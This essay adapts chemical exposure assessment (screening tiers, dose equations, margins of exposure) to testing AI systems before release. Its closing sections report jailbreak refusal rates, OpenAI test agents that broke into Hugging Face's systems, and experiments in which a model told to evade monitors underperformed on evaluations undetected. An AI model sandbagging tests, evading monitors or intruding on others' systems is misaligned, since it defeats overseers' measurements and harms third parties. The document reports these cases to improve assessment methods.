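# Worst-case and population-averaged exposure in assessing AI systems before release

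## What exposure assessment is and how its stages work

Exposure assessment is the part of risk assessment that estimates who comes into contact with something harmful, how often, for how long and under what conditions. Regulators have used it for decades to decide which chemicals may go on the market and with what precautions. A similar question now comes up before the release of an AI system. Assessors can test the system under the most harmful conditions that someone could plausibly arrange, with skilled effort and the safeguards removed, or they can estimate a population average, which is the total expected harm divided by the number of users, messages or tasks. The two results can differ greatly, and a decision to release may depend on which one decision-makers rely on.

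Chemical assessors rarely choose between worst-case and population-averaged exposure. They start with a fast, pessimistic calculation and do a slower, more realistic one only where the first is inconclusive. How well this sequence would work for AI depends on why it works for chemicals.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Deltamethrin is an insecticide that manufacturers put on mosquito nets. In *Using exposure bands for rapid decision making in the RISK21 tiered exposure assessment*, Dellarco, Zaleski and colleagues (2017) describe a hypothetical sports company that treats nets with deltamethrin for summer camps in Texas. RISK21 is a project of the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, a nonprofit partly funded by industry, and several of the authors worked for chemical companies.

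A thing's *hazard* is its ability to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Deltamethrin acts on the nervous system, and a sealed drum of it has the same hazard as a treated net over a child's bed. Toxicologists summarize the hazard with a point of departure, the dose in a toxicity study that they start from when calculating a safe level for people. For deltamethrin taken by mouth, Dellarco and colleagues used 11 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day).

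*Exposure* is the contact itself. The three groups in this case are workers who dip the nets, children aged 6 to 12 who sleep under them for two weeks, and neighbours of the factory who drink the local water and eat the local fish.

*Vulnerability* covers the differences between people that make the same contact more harmful for some of them, or that make contact more likely in the first place. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency, devote a whole chapter to life stages and vulnerable groups. In the net case vulnerability enters as a number. The assessors wanted adult doses to stay 100 times below the point of departure and children's doses 300 times below it. (The published factor of 300 applies to children up to the age of six. Dellarco and colleagues used it for the older campers too, which errs on the careful side.)

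*Risk* is the chance and severity of harm when hazard, exposure and vulnerability combine. Without exposure there is no risk, however toxic the substance. Dellarco and colleagues therefore want assessors to estimate exposure early. They complain that assessors often do this late or not at all, and spend money on toxicity data that nobody needed.

### The dose equation and the people it describes

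For a chemical, the standard measure of exposure is an average daily dose:

Dose = (C × IR × EF × ED) ÷ (BW × AT)

C is the concentration of the substance in whatever carries it, for example in milligrams per litre of water. IR is the intake rate in litres per day, EF is the exposure frequency in days per year, and ED is the exposure duration in years. BW is body weight in kilograms, and AT is the averaging time, the number of days over which the assessor averages the total. The result is in mg/kg/day.

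Water can hold at most about 0.002 milligrams of dissolved deltamethrin per litre, so Dellarco and colleagues assumed that the drinking water of the factory's neighbours held that much. They combined this concentration with an intake of 2.958 litres a day, the 95th percentile for American adults, and a body weight of 80 kilograms, the mean. People drink water every day, so frequency times duration equals the averaging time and the three terms cancel. That leaves 0.002 × 2.958 ÷ 80, or about 0.00007 mg/kg/day.

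The averaging time can change the dose estimate a great deal. A child who takes in 2.79 mg/kg on each of 14 camp days has an average dose of 2.79 mg/kg/day over the camp and 0.11 mg/kg/day over the year. Which figure is right depends on whether the harm follows from a single day's exposure or from accumulation over a long period, which is why food safety has separate acute and chronic limits.

Every term in the equation varies from person to person, so an assessor must also say whose dose the result describes. A *bounding estimate* is deliberately higher than anyone's actual exposure, and assessors use it to rule things out. The solubility figure is a bound because a neighbour's drinking water cannot hold more dissolved deltamethrin than that. But the final drinking-water dose is not strictly a bound, because one adult in twenty drinks more than 2.958 litres and many weigh less than 80 kilograms.

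*High-end exposure* is the exposure of real people near the top of the distribution. EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types* places it above the 90th percentile but no higher than the most exposed person in the population. *Central tendency* describes a typical person's exposure, using the median, the mean or the most common value. The choice among these three measures matters when a distribution has a long upper tail. Exposure data often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those logarithms is 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median and the 95th percentile is 5.2 times the median. Gephart, Tell and Triemer (1994), in *Exposure Factors Manual*, prefer the median or the most common value because a few extreme people can raise the mean. That preference is sensible for describing a typical person but wrong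 for estimating the total harm in a population, because where harm is proportional to dose, the total is the mean times the number of people.

Assessors compare a dose with the hazard by dividing the point of departure by the estimated exposure. The result is the *margin of exposure*, and a larger margin is better. *Potential Health Risks of Chemicals in Car Colorant Products*, a two-stage assessment of consumer products, also uses the hazard quotient, which is the exposure divided by a reference dose, so a larger quotient is worse. Regulators usually start from a required margin of 100, which multiplies a factor of ten, in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, by another factor of ten, in case some people are more sensitive than others.

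A margin means little without the percentile of exposure at which it was calculated. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have acute effects on the nervous system* (2020) reports that European risk managers had agreed to look further at any group of pesticides whose combined margin fell below 100 at the 99.9th percentile. For the group with the lowest margins, the refined estimates were well above 100 at the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th, but the same data gave margins between 40 and 59 for toddlers and other children at the 99.9th.

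### From screening to refined assessment

A *screening assessment* is a quick first assessment that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions and is meant to clear only what is clearly safe. A *refined assessment* comes later and replaces those assumptions with measured data and distributions. EPA has recommended working through them in rounds since its 1992 guidelines, because each added layer of detail should be worth the resources it takes.

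The assessor first defines the question that the assessment has to answer, because the right method is the simplest one that can answer it. They then run the screen, which needs only existing data, default values and one number for each input, usually set for the person they expect to be most exposed. A simple equation turns these into a single pessimistic estimate of the dose.

The assessor then decides whether the result is detailed enough, and whether they are confident enough in it, for the purpose at hand. If so, the work stops there. If not, a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most, and the assessor concentrates on those. In the net case, the screen estimated a worker's exposure at about 14 mg/kg/day for each activity, with 13.7 coming through the skin and 0.3 through the lungs, so better data on the factory air would have been a waste of money.

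EPA lists several ways to refine an exposure assessment. The assessor can measure concentrations at the site, or replace default assumptions about people's habits with the habits of those who live or work there. A better model may also help, such as one that tracks how a substance disperses and settles instead of treating the air over a town as a single well-mixed box. The assessor can also replace single numbers with probability distributions. A computer then draws a random value for each input, calculates the dose, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of doses. Peterson, Barber and Schleier did this for insecticide-treated nets in Africa, using 17 age groups to capture differences in body weight and sleeping habits.

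After each refinement, the assessor checks again whether the answer is good enough. The assessment ends when it is, or when the data, time or money runs out. EPA says many assessments end because one of these runs out. Stopping for lack of money does not show that anything is safe.

Refinement addresses both uncertainty and variability, which a screen combines. *Uncertainty* is the assessor's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Variability* is the real difference between people, which more data can describe better but not remove. A high default for water intake, for example, allows for both the assessor's lack of knowledge and the people who drink a lot of water. When new data lower that default, it is worth checking that the new value still accounts for those people.

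The RISK21 version has four tiers. Tier 0 uses little more than a substance's physical properties and broad categories of use. Tier 1 applies conservative models to the specific use, Tier 2 adds measurements and probability distributions, and Tier 3 adds evidence from inside the body, such as blood or urine samples. An assessor with good data can start at a higher tier.

Assessors work in stages because there are too many chemicals to study each one closely. A 1999 law required Canada to consider 23,000 substances. After screening, a substance can be recommended for no further action, placed on a priority list for fuller study, or added to the list of toxic substances that may need controls.

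### What a pass and a fail mean

If a screen overstates everyone's exposure and its estimate is still below the safe level, the true exposure must be below it too, so the assessor can clear the substance without knowing the true figure. If the estimate is above the safe level, the true exposure could be above or below it, and the assessor has more work to do. *How to Obtain a Reliable Estimate of Occupational Exposure?*, a review of workplace exposure models, describes the usual rule, which is to move to a more advanced model or take measurements when the estimate exceeds the exposure limit.

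Most substances fail a crude screen, so failing one is very little evidence that a substance is dangerous. Dellarco and colleagues tried their Tier 0 tables on eight workplace substances. Under worst-case assumptions, just one fell clearly below its exposure limit. Better information about the processes cleared one more, and ventilation data cleared no others. In a larger set of about 130 substances, for which they had almost no exposure information, the tables cleared about 14 per cent.

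What happens after a failed tier is partly a matter of policy, because the result doesn't determine who has to do the extra work. Under the European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023), a failed tier supports the conclusion that high risk "cannot be excluded", and the conclusion stands unless refinements are available. That puts pressure on whoever wants the product approved. A regulator could instead treat an unresolved fail as no finding, and the same calculations would then lead to a very different set of products on the market.

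A pass is reliable only if the assumptions were pessimistic, and a screen can be very pessimistic about most inputs yet overlook the one that matters. The RISK21 tables for pollution spread a national total of emissions over the general population. Dellarco and colleagues warn that the results may not describe people who live close to a source, such as the factory's neighbours in their own case. The separate estimate from solubility covers that gap for water and fish. Their adult weight of 80 kilograms was also less cautious than the 60 kilograms that the World Health Organization (WHO) had used. Neither choice changed a result here, but either could turn a fail into a pass for another substance.

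### How pessimistic inputs compound

A screening assessment that uses a high value for every input produces an estimate much more pessimistic than any one of those values.

Suppose exposure is the product of three factors, such as concentration, daily intake and hours of contact. Assume the factors are independent and lognormal, and that their logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ. A careful assessor picks the 95th percentile of each factor, which lies 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale, and multiplies the three values to get a screening estimate. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so on that scale the estimate lies 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above the median of the product.

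The true product spreads out more slowly than that because variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of its logarithm is √3 × σ, or 1.732σ. The screening estimate is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. One person in twenty exceeds each value the assessor chose, but only roughly one in 450 exceeds the resulting dose. With two factors the estimate falls at the 99th percentile, and with five at about the 99.99th.

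The size of the overshoot depends on σ, although the percentile does not. The product of the three 95th percentiles is 2.8 times the true 95th percentile of exposure when σ is 0.5, and 8 times when σ is 1.

This calculation assumes that the three inputs are independent. If the same people had the highest concentration, the highest intake and the longest contact, the product of the three extreme values would be the true 95th percentile. Real cases lie somewhere in between, and a screen that uses a single number for each input can't be used to determine where.

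Gephart and colleagues, who worked for Exxon, checked in this way the limits that New Jersey's environmental department had proposed for chemicals in soil. The department had calculated them from a few average inputs and many worst-case ones, such as a working life of 25 years at one site. Gephart and colleagues replaced the single numbers with distributions and simulated the resulting range of limits. For benzene on industrial land, the proposed limit was 13 milligrams per kilogram of soil, and 99.2 per cent of the simulated limits were less strict. The share was above 99.9 per cent for naphthalene on industrial land, but 89.5 per cent for benzene on residential land.

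The authors stress how extreme the limits were. I would be wary of relying on that claim without the numbers themselves. Their median industrial limit for benzene is 300 times laxer than the state's, but this is probably due in large part to a very low estimate of how much soil adults swallow, and they rate the data behind that estimate as poor.

The finding that strictness varies between chemicals is more solid. The same procedure gave a limit stricter than 90% of simulated values for one chemical and 99.9% for another, and nobody could have predicted from the inputs which chemical would get which result.

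### A screen checked against a detailed assessment

The net case shows how much a screen and a refined estimate can differ. For the workers, Dellarco and colleagues looked up the exposures from transferring the liquid and dipping the nets, and added them to get 28 mg/kg/day. For the children, they took the table's value for bedding, 27.9 mg/kg/day, which assumes that the insecticide makes up 10 per cent of the article's weight. Because the nets would hold less than 1 per cent, the researchers divided that value by ten to get 2.79. For the neighbours, the total was 0.0074, with fish contributing far more than drinking water.

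In the refined round, the workers spent at most an hour a day on each task and wore gloves that cut skin contact tenfold, and their bodies absorbed only 5 per cent of what reached the skin. The new estimate for children started from the amount of deltamethrin on the net, which is 25 milligrams per square metre. A sleeping child touches 0.133 square metres of the net, 2.5 per cent of the insecticide there rubs off, and 5 per cent of that gets through the skin. For a child of 40 kilograms, the weight WHO used, this comes to 0.0001 mg/kg/day.

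The margins below follow from dividing 11 mg/kg/day by each estimate.

| Person | Screen (mg/kg/day) | Margin | Refined (mg/kg/day) | Margin | Margin wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 28 | 0.4 | 0.098 | 112 | 100 |
| Child at camp | 2.79 | 4 | 0.0001 | 110,000 | 300 |
| Neighbour | 0.0074 | 1,500 | at most 0.00012 | 92,000 | 100 |

The workers and the children failed the screen badly. The single figure for the neighbours passed, but Dellarco and colleagues allowed for a 16-fold error in either direction, which made the result borderline. After refining the assessment, they judged all three groups adequately protected and stopped.

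The children's estimate fell by a factor of almost 28,000 because the table could not account for how little insecticide was on the net to begin with. At the screening dose, a 40-kilogram child would absorb 112 milligrams a day, which is all the insecticide on about four and a half square metres of net.

The authors used a detailed 2004 WHO assessment of treated nets as a benchmark. Their screening figures were orders of magnitude above WHO's estimates, as expected of a screen. Their refined figure for adults was of a similar order to WHO's, and the one for children was about ten times lower. They attribute the differences to the choice of data, noting that WHO assumed 10 per cent absorption through the skin where they assumed 5. Both assessments relied on models, since nobody measured the dose of a child under a net. The comparison supports the claim that the screen was conservative, but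 it is weaker evidence that the refined figures are right.

That hardly matters for the children, because a dose ten times higher would still leave a margin of about 11,000. But for the workers, using WHO's 10 per cent absorption raises the dose from 0.098 to 0.153 mg/kg/day and lowers the margin from 112 to 72. The assessors wanted a margin of at least 100, so this one defensible change to an input turns the pass back into a fail.

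### Where AI strains the method

The dose equation works because it measures exposure in a constant unit, such as the milligram. Two half doses make roughly one dose, and dividing by body weight puts a child and an adult on the same scale. AI systems have no such unit. An assessor can count messages, tasks or hours of use, but one answer that helps somebody over a hard step in making a weapon may matter more than a million answers about recipes. The person harmed may also never have used the system, as when a fraudster uses it to write to a pensioner. Multiplying a failure rate by a volume of use is still often worth doing, but the result is a count of events, and somebody has to judge separately how bad each event is.

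The net case also depends on a fixed use, since people sleep under a net and nobody tries to get the largest possible dose out of it. Users of a general-purpose AI system choose what to do with it, and some of them look for harmful uses. Combining three 95th percentiles overstates exposure when the factors vary independently, but a determined misuser brings skill, time, tools and persistence together, so for that person the combination of extremes may be a fair description. Solubility also caps the deltamethrin in a glass of water, while no comparable constant limits how much harm a person can do with a capable model. An assessor who wants a bounding estimate therefore has to get it from testing, and can never rule out that a more skilled tester would have found something worse.

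Deltamethrin was the same molecule in 2017 as in 2004, so Dellarco and colleagues could reuse WHO's figures for how nets release it. Chemical law has rules for new uses of old substances, but the substances themselves don't change. A developer can alter an AI system's training, instructions, tools and safeguards without changing its name, so a failure rate measured in March may not hold for the version people use in June. Refinement is the expensive stage of an assessment, and for AI the data it produces can go out of date within months.

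## Describing who and what will be exposed

The assessors of the treated mosquito nets could list everyone who might be exposed: the workers, the campers and the factory's neighbours. The developer of a general-purpose AI system has to draw up a similar list for a product whose users decide what it is for. The result is an *exposure scenario*, a written description of the users, uses, access, tools and safeguards for which the assessor will estimate exposure. Every later number depends on this scenario, because a failure rate measured for adults who chat in English is a poor guide to the rate for teenagers, or for software that calls the same model thousands of times an hour.

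A scenario first identifies the people who will use the system and those it will affect without their using it, then lists the purposes of use, including harmful ones. "Malicious users" is too vague an entry, because a bored teenager and a criminal gang require different tests. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of EU commitments for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, gives a more precise description. Its glossary defines one attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to a million euros and existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the target. That definition is about attacks on organisations, but a scenario for fraud or weapons could specify skill, time and money in the same way.

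Exposure also depends on the access route. In a chat application, the developer can see the conversation and block it. Through a programming interface, other companies' software sends the requests, and the developer may know nothing about the person using that software. An agent with tools can send emails, run code or spend money, so one instruction may lead to hundreds of actions that nobody checks. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards, and the developer has no logs of its use. A company may offer one model through all four routes, and each route needs its own estimate.

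The scenario also has to state which safeguards are on. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats a model as a family of versions with different tools and safeguards. When it refers to the risks of a "model", it generally means the most advanced versions, those versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. A company that follows this reading can't assess only its popular product.

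The last entries are the scale of use and the time span. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon. Without a horizon, the total is undefined, because a system that causes one serious injury a month causes one injury over a month and sixty over five years.

How finely to divide a description of exposure is a matter of judgement. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a broad scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, and splits it into facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence. Such scenarios could be split indefinitely, but a sensible place to stop is where another division would change neither the estimate nor the safeguards.

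### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in AI systems

The division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability carries over to AI fairly well. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow it from research on natural disasters and show that different AI systems are risky for different reasons. With software that looks for skin cancer, the hazard dominates, because a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system that picks videos and advertisements does much less harm to any one person, but it reaches almost everybody on the large platforms. Social robots for older people or autistic children work in small, controlled settings and mostly make social mistakes, so the main concern is the vulnerability of the people who use them.

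Each component also has its own remedies. A developer can reduce the hazard by restricting what the model will answer, or reduce exposure by restricting who may use it. Age limits reduce exposure, at least in principle. Ferrigno and colleagues add a fourth component, response, for the measures already in place against a harm. In an exposure scenario, those measures go under safeguards.

Exposure to general-purpose language models is harder to describe because nobody can list all their uses before release. Zanotti and colleagues call them multi-hazard systems, since the same model can misdiagnose a patient, misjudge the stock market and help write malware. They suggest admitting a limited group of users first and learning from what happens, but they acknowledge that a small trial will miss some harms that appear only when a whole society uses the system. The first scenario for such a system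 will therefore be incomplete, and the assessor should date it and expect to revise it.

Inconsistent terminology is a further difficulty. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, vulnerability combines an actor's exposure and sensitivity, so a high score could reflect either a great deal of contact with AI or severe harm from a little. Labour economists use "exposure" to mean how far AI could do the tasks in a job. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that such tasks may never go to an AI, because of limited access, the cost of integration or low demand. A chemical assessor wouldn't call that exposure, since no contact has taken place.

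### Exposure of people who never use the system

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of exposure. *Personal exposure* is use that someone chooses, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. *Ambient exposure* comes from decisions and content that reach people whether or not they use AI themselves, as when software ranks their news, decides their insurance claim, or sets their place in an emergency department's queue.

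The distinction comes from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the concentration in the shared air and personal exposure is what one individual takes in. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. AI can help people as well as harm them, moderate use may be good where heavy use is bad, and the two kinds of exposure overlap. One person's use can also become another's ambient exposure. If a landlord asks an assistant to rank applicants for a flat, the landlord is the user, but the applicants bear most of the consequences.

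People who choose to use a search engine may be exposed to AI they did not choose. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, while about half never use a chatbot. So at least about one adult in ten reads AI-written text but never uses a chatbot.

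Asking people about their exposure to AI misses much of the ambient kind. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a late-2024 Gallup study which found that about 99 per cent of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36 per cent realised that those products use AI. The 99 per cent figure counts navigation apps, so it is little evidence of harm, but the gap between the two figures shows how poorly people can report ambient exposure.

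For personal exposure, Parikh and colleagues propose five things to record about each individual:

- access, meaning connection, devices and technical skill
- tool portfolio, meaning which systems the person uses and through which channels
- intensity, meaning how often and how long they use them, and whether use is rising or falling
- purpose, such as work, health, emotional support or entertainment
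- dependency, meaning how far they rely on the system and how acceptable that is around them

Intensity of use is the closest match to frequency and duration in the dose equation. Purpose and dependency have no counterpart in the equation, but they may matter more. Two people who each send 50 messages a week have the same intensity of use, even if one is planning dinners and the other is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

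### Uneven use and the missing denominator

Parikh and colleagues use figures from a Brookings survey of 1,163 American adults in June 2025. Among people without a high school diploma, 73 per cent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Daily use was 20 or 21 per cent among people who had been to college and 8 per cent among those who had not. Use for health followed a different pattern, at 30 per cent among Black adults, 16 per cent among White adults and 9 per cent among Hispanic adults. An assessor who knew only how many people use AI would have guessed wrong about who asks it for medical advice.

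Some of these groups are small. The highest rate of daily use, 30 per cent, was in a mixed category of 112 people, for which sampling error alone is eight or nine percentage points either way. The figures also go out of date quickly. The *AI Adoption Report* (2025) from NORC, which runs the survey panel, found that daily use rose steadily between April and August 2025 and that adoption grew fastest among people on lower incomes.

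Company logs are larger and more recent than any survey, but they contain only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare them to a study of smoking that looks only at people who buy cigarettes. If the logs show 7,000 users in distress in one week, the company still cannot tell whether distress is more common among its users than among everyone else. The logs also omit people who stopped using the product after a bad experience, as well as the landlord's applicants.

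Whether a company's logs are enough depends on the question. They are the best source for calculating how often a model fails per message, because that calculation needs only messages. To estimate what share of a population the system harms, the company also needs the number of people in that population. To find out whether the system causes the distress its users express, the company needs to compare them with people who don't use it.

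Even when a survey has a proper denominator, readers can easily misread what it counted. Brookings found that 57 per cent of adults used generative AI for some personal purpose. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* also gives 57 per cent, from a Census Bureau survey in the same month, but those respondents reported whether *anyone in their household* had used AI in the past two months. The second figure would include people who had not used AI themselves but lived with someone who had.

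### One failure rate in several units

A hypothetical assistant has 10 million weekly users, who send it 1 billion messages a week, an average of 100 each. Each user message and its reply count together as one message. People use the assistant through a chat application with its normal safeguards on, and the assessment covers the first year after release. In this example, one message in a million produces a serious failure, which the developer defined beforehand.

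| Unit | What one failure per million messages means |
|---|---|
| Message | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conversation of ten messages | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average user, per week | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average user, per year | about 1 in 190 |
| All users, per week | 1,000 failures |
| All users, per year | 52,000 failures |

A developer that tolerates one failure per 100,000 messages would release this assistant with a tenfold margin, while a regulator that tolerates 10,000 failures a year would block it based on the same test result. Both calculations would be correct, because the developer limits the failure rate per message and the regulator limits the total number of failures per year.

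The rows for conversations and individual users assume that failures occur at random. If the week's 1,000 failures all happened to 50 people, only one user in 200,000 would see a failure, but each of those 50 would see twenty.

In real use, sensitive messages cluster among some users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the hypothetical assistant would receive 100,000 such messages a week from 7,000 people, or about 14 each. If the same messages were spread at random across all users, they would come from almost 100,000 people. These are counts of users who may be unwell, and the assistant may have answered most of them properly. OpenAI also warns that it tolerates some false alarms in detection and that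 the estimates may change materially.

The company reports that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit *or implicit* signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures use different criteria as well as different units, so dividing one by the other would not give the number of messages per person.

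Assessors can miss some failures if they read single messages without the conversation that came before. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Each reply might then look acceptable even though the conversation as a whole was dangerous. In another post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows longer.

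An assessor can learn almost nothing about the risk of deliberate misuse from the failure rate per message. Suppose that 10,000 of the billion weekly messages are serious attempts to get forbidden help, and that all 1,000 failures are among them. Each attempt then has a one in ten chance of success, and someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If there were a million attempts a week, the same 1,000 failures would mean that only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The overall average is one in a million in both cases, so the assessor has to know the number of attempts or test the success rate directly.

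### Common faults in a scenario

Developers tend to describe the uses they had in mind, and the law can encourage this. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act sets out an impact assessment for organisations that deploy certain high-risk systems. According to Ferrigno and colleagues, it covers how often and how long the organisation will use the system, and the processes in which it will do so "in line with its intended purpose". A developer who copied that wording for a general-purpose assistant would list intended uses such as tutoring and coding, but leave out misuses such as fraud.

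Article 27 covers bystanders better because the organisation must identify the groups that its use may affect and the specific harms they face. Product teams easily forget these people, who have no accounts and file no support tickets. Incident reports can be used to check for such omissions, since the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a company reporting a serious incident to say who the victim or affected group was, as far as it knows. The scenario is wrong if people it leaves out keep appearing in those reports.

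It is harder to spot when a failure rate looks low because the denominator includes many trivial messages. If the hypothetical developer adds a feature that generates another billion trivial messages a week, the failure rate halves to one in two million, but the same 1,000 failures occur. A test set can also make failures seem more common than they are. OpenAI scored its updated model at 91 per cent compliance on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to go wrong. Multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by the number of such messages in ordinary use would greatly overstate the failures.

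Relative reductions leave out the starting rate. OpenAI estimates that its update cut undesired replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65 per cent in real use, but gives no rate before or after. For the hypothetical assistant, a 65 per cent cut would prevent 650 failures a week if there had been 1,000 a week before, and 650,000 if there had been a million.

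## Running a conservative first screen

Before a release, nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model or how hard they will try. Assessors running a worst-case test set this problem aside by assuming that someone skilled and persistent will try. They give that person every plausible advantage and see what the model can do. If the model still does nothing dangerous, the number of people who would try to misuse it hardly matters. After a dangerous result, the assessors know a lot more about the hazard but almost nothing more about exposure.

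A first screen of an AI model has the same purpose as a chemical screen but is done very differently. A chemical assessor makes a screen pessimistic by entering high values in an equation. Model testers have to get the model to do the harmful thing, or something close to it, so their skill limits how pessimistic the result can be.

### How testers make the conditions pessimistic

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task when given a plain request may succeed with better instructions, or with software that lets it run code and correct its mistakes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which models need special protection, testers use the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. This is conservative because few users make that much effort. Elicitation takes specialists' time,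 and testers never know when they have finished.

Testers also remove the safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and may have to train a separate variant to get one. Customers don't receive this version, so the result overstates what most of them could get. But refusals are a poor guide to the worst case. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's refusals, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent. At Astra's rate, someone who made twenty independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals, so this is not the success rate against the product.

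A developer that removes safeguards for a test must guard a version more dangerous than anything it sells, and the test doesn't show how well the product's own safeguards work. The test can also harm bystanders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

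The resources testers assume an attacker has depend on how the model will be released. If OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, for example, its testers should retrain the model for harmful tasks, because an attacker could do the same. Using skilled testers is conservative where most real misusers would be less skilled, but their results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns help to novices with a basic technical background. An expert who gets useful answers from a model already knows which questions to ask and which answers are wrong. Only a trial with novices doing real laboratory work could show how much the answers would help someone who knows neither.

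Ample computing power gives the attacker more attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 40 independent attempts. Counting that as a success is reasonable for software attacks, because the attacker can run each one and see whether it works. It is far too pessimistic for a biological procedure, since each attempt may take weeks and a failure may be hard to recognise. Screening biological procedures this way therefore uses extra computing power and produces false alarms.

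The result of a screen also depends on what the model is compared with. *Uplift* is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the other resources they have. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This makes the uplift larger than it would be against today's internet, where people can use many other AI models. A series of models also can't each pass by adding only a little to the last. But a model can fail for giving help that people could already get elsewhere.

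### Where to set the alarm

The last choice is the score at which a model fails. Assessors set it below the level that would worry them, because test scores vary by chance and testers may miss part of what a model can do.

Suppose a developer would be seriously worried by a model that could solve 60 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks. The developer tests each model on 50 of these tasks, and the results are independent. The table gives the chance that a model passes at each of two alarm levels.

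| Model | Alarm at 30 tasks solved | Alarm at 23 tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Can solve 60 per cent, and testers bring out all of it | 44% | 2% |
| Can solve 60 per cent, but testers bring out only 48 | 94% | 34% |
| Can solve 40 per cent, and testers bring out all of it | 99.7% | 77% |

With the alarm set at 30 tasks, the level of concern itself, a model that ought to fail passes by luck almost half the time. Lowering the alarm to 23 nearly removes that error, but it also sends almost a quarter of models well below the level of concern on to closer study (bottom row).

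The middle row is more worrying. If the testers bring out only four-fifths of what later users will get, even the lower alarm lets through a third of the models that should fail. A larger set of tasks would lower that share, but only because the 48 per cent that the testers bring out is just above the alarm, which is at 46. If they brought out only 44 per cent, a larger set would make a wrongful pass more likely, and with enough tasks almost certain, because more data reduce random error in the score but don't correct for weak elicitation.

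### What a pass depends on

Model tests have no equivalent of the solubility limit in the net case. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use.

When a model passes, the testers know that they could not get it to do something dangerous. To conclude that nobody else will, they have to assume that they were at least as skilled as later users, or that the alarm threshold was low enough to make up the difference. A fail needs no such assumption, because a model that produced a working attack for the testers can produce one.

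The elicitation methods used in a test can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Someone may publish better supporting software six months after the test, and users will then get more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI says it watches for such changes and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that deliberately underperformed would look harmless however hard the testers worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes experiments in which Astra, when told to evade its monitors, was able to underperform on evaluations without being detected. The experiments are not evidence that Astra does this unprompted.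 They do show that when a model scores low, the absence of alerts from the monitors is little further evidence that it lacks the capability.

Under OpenAI's framework, testers respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a form of elicitation that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored. This is sensible on paper, but the second option is difficult in practice because testers would have to estimate a score they have never seen.

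New tools can also invalidate a pass. A model that cannot carry out an attack from a chat window might manage it with a web browser, saved notes and a week to work. Tools can change soon after release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework calls for new tests if a significant new feature makes the existing report on the model's capabilities no longer reasonably applicable, but someone at the company has to notice that this has happened.

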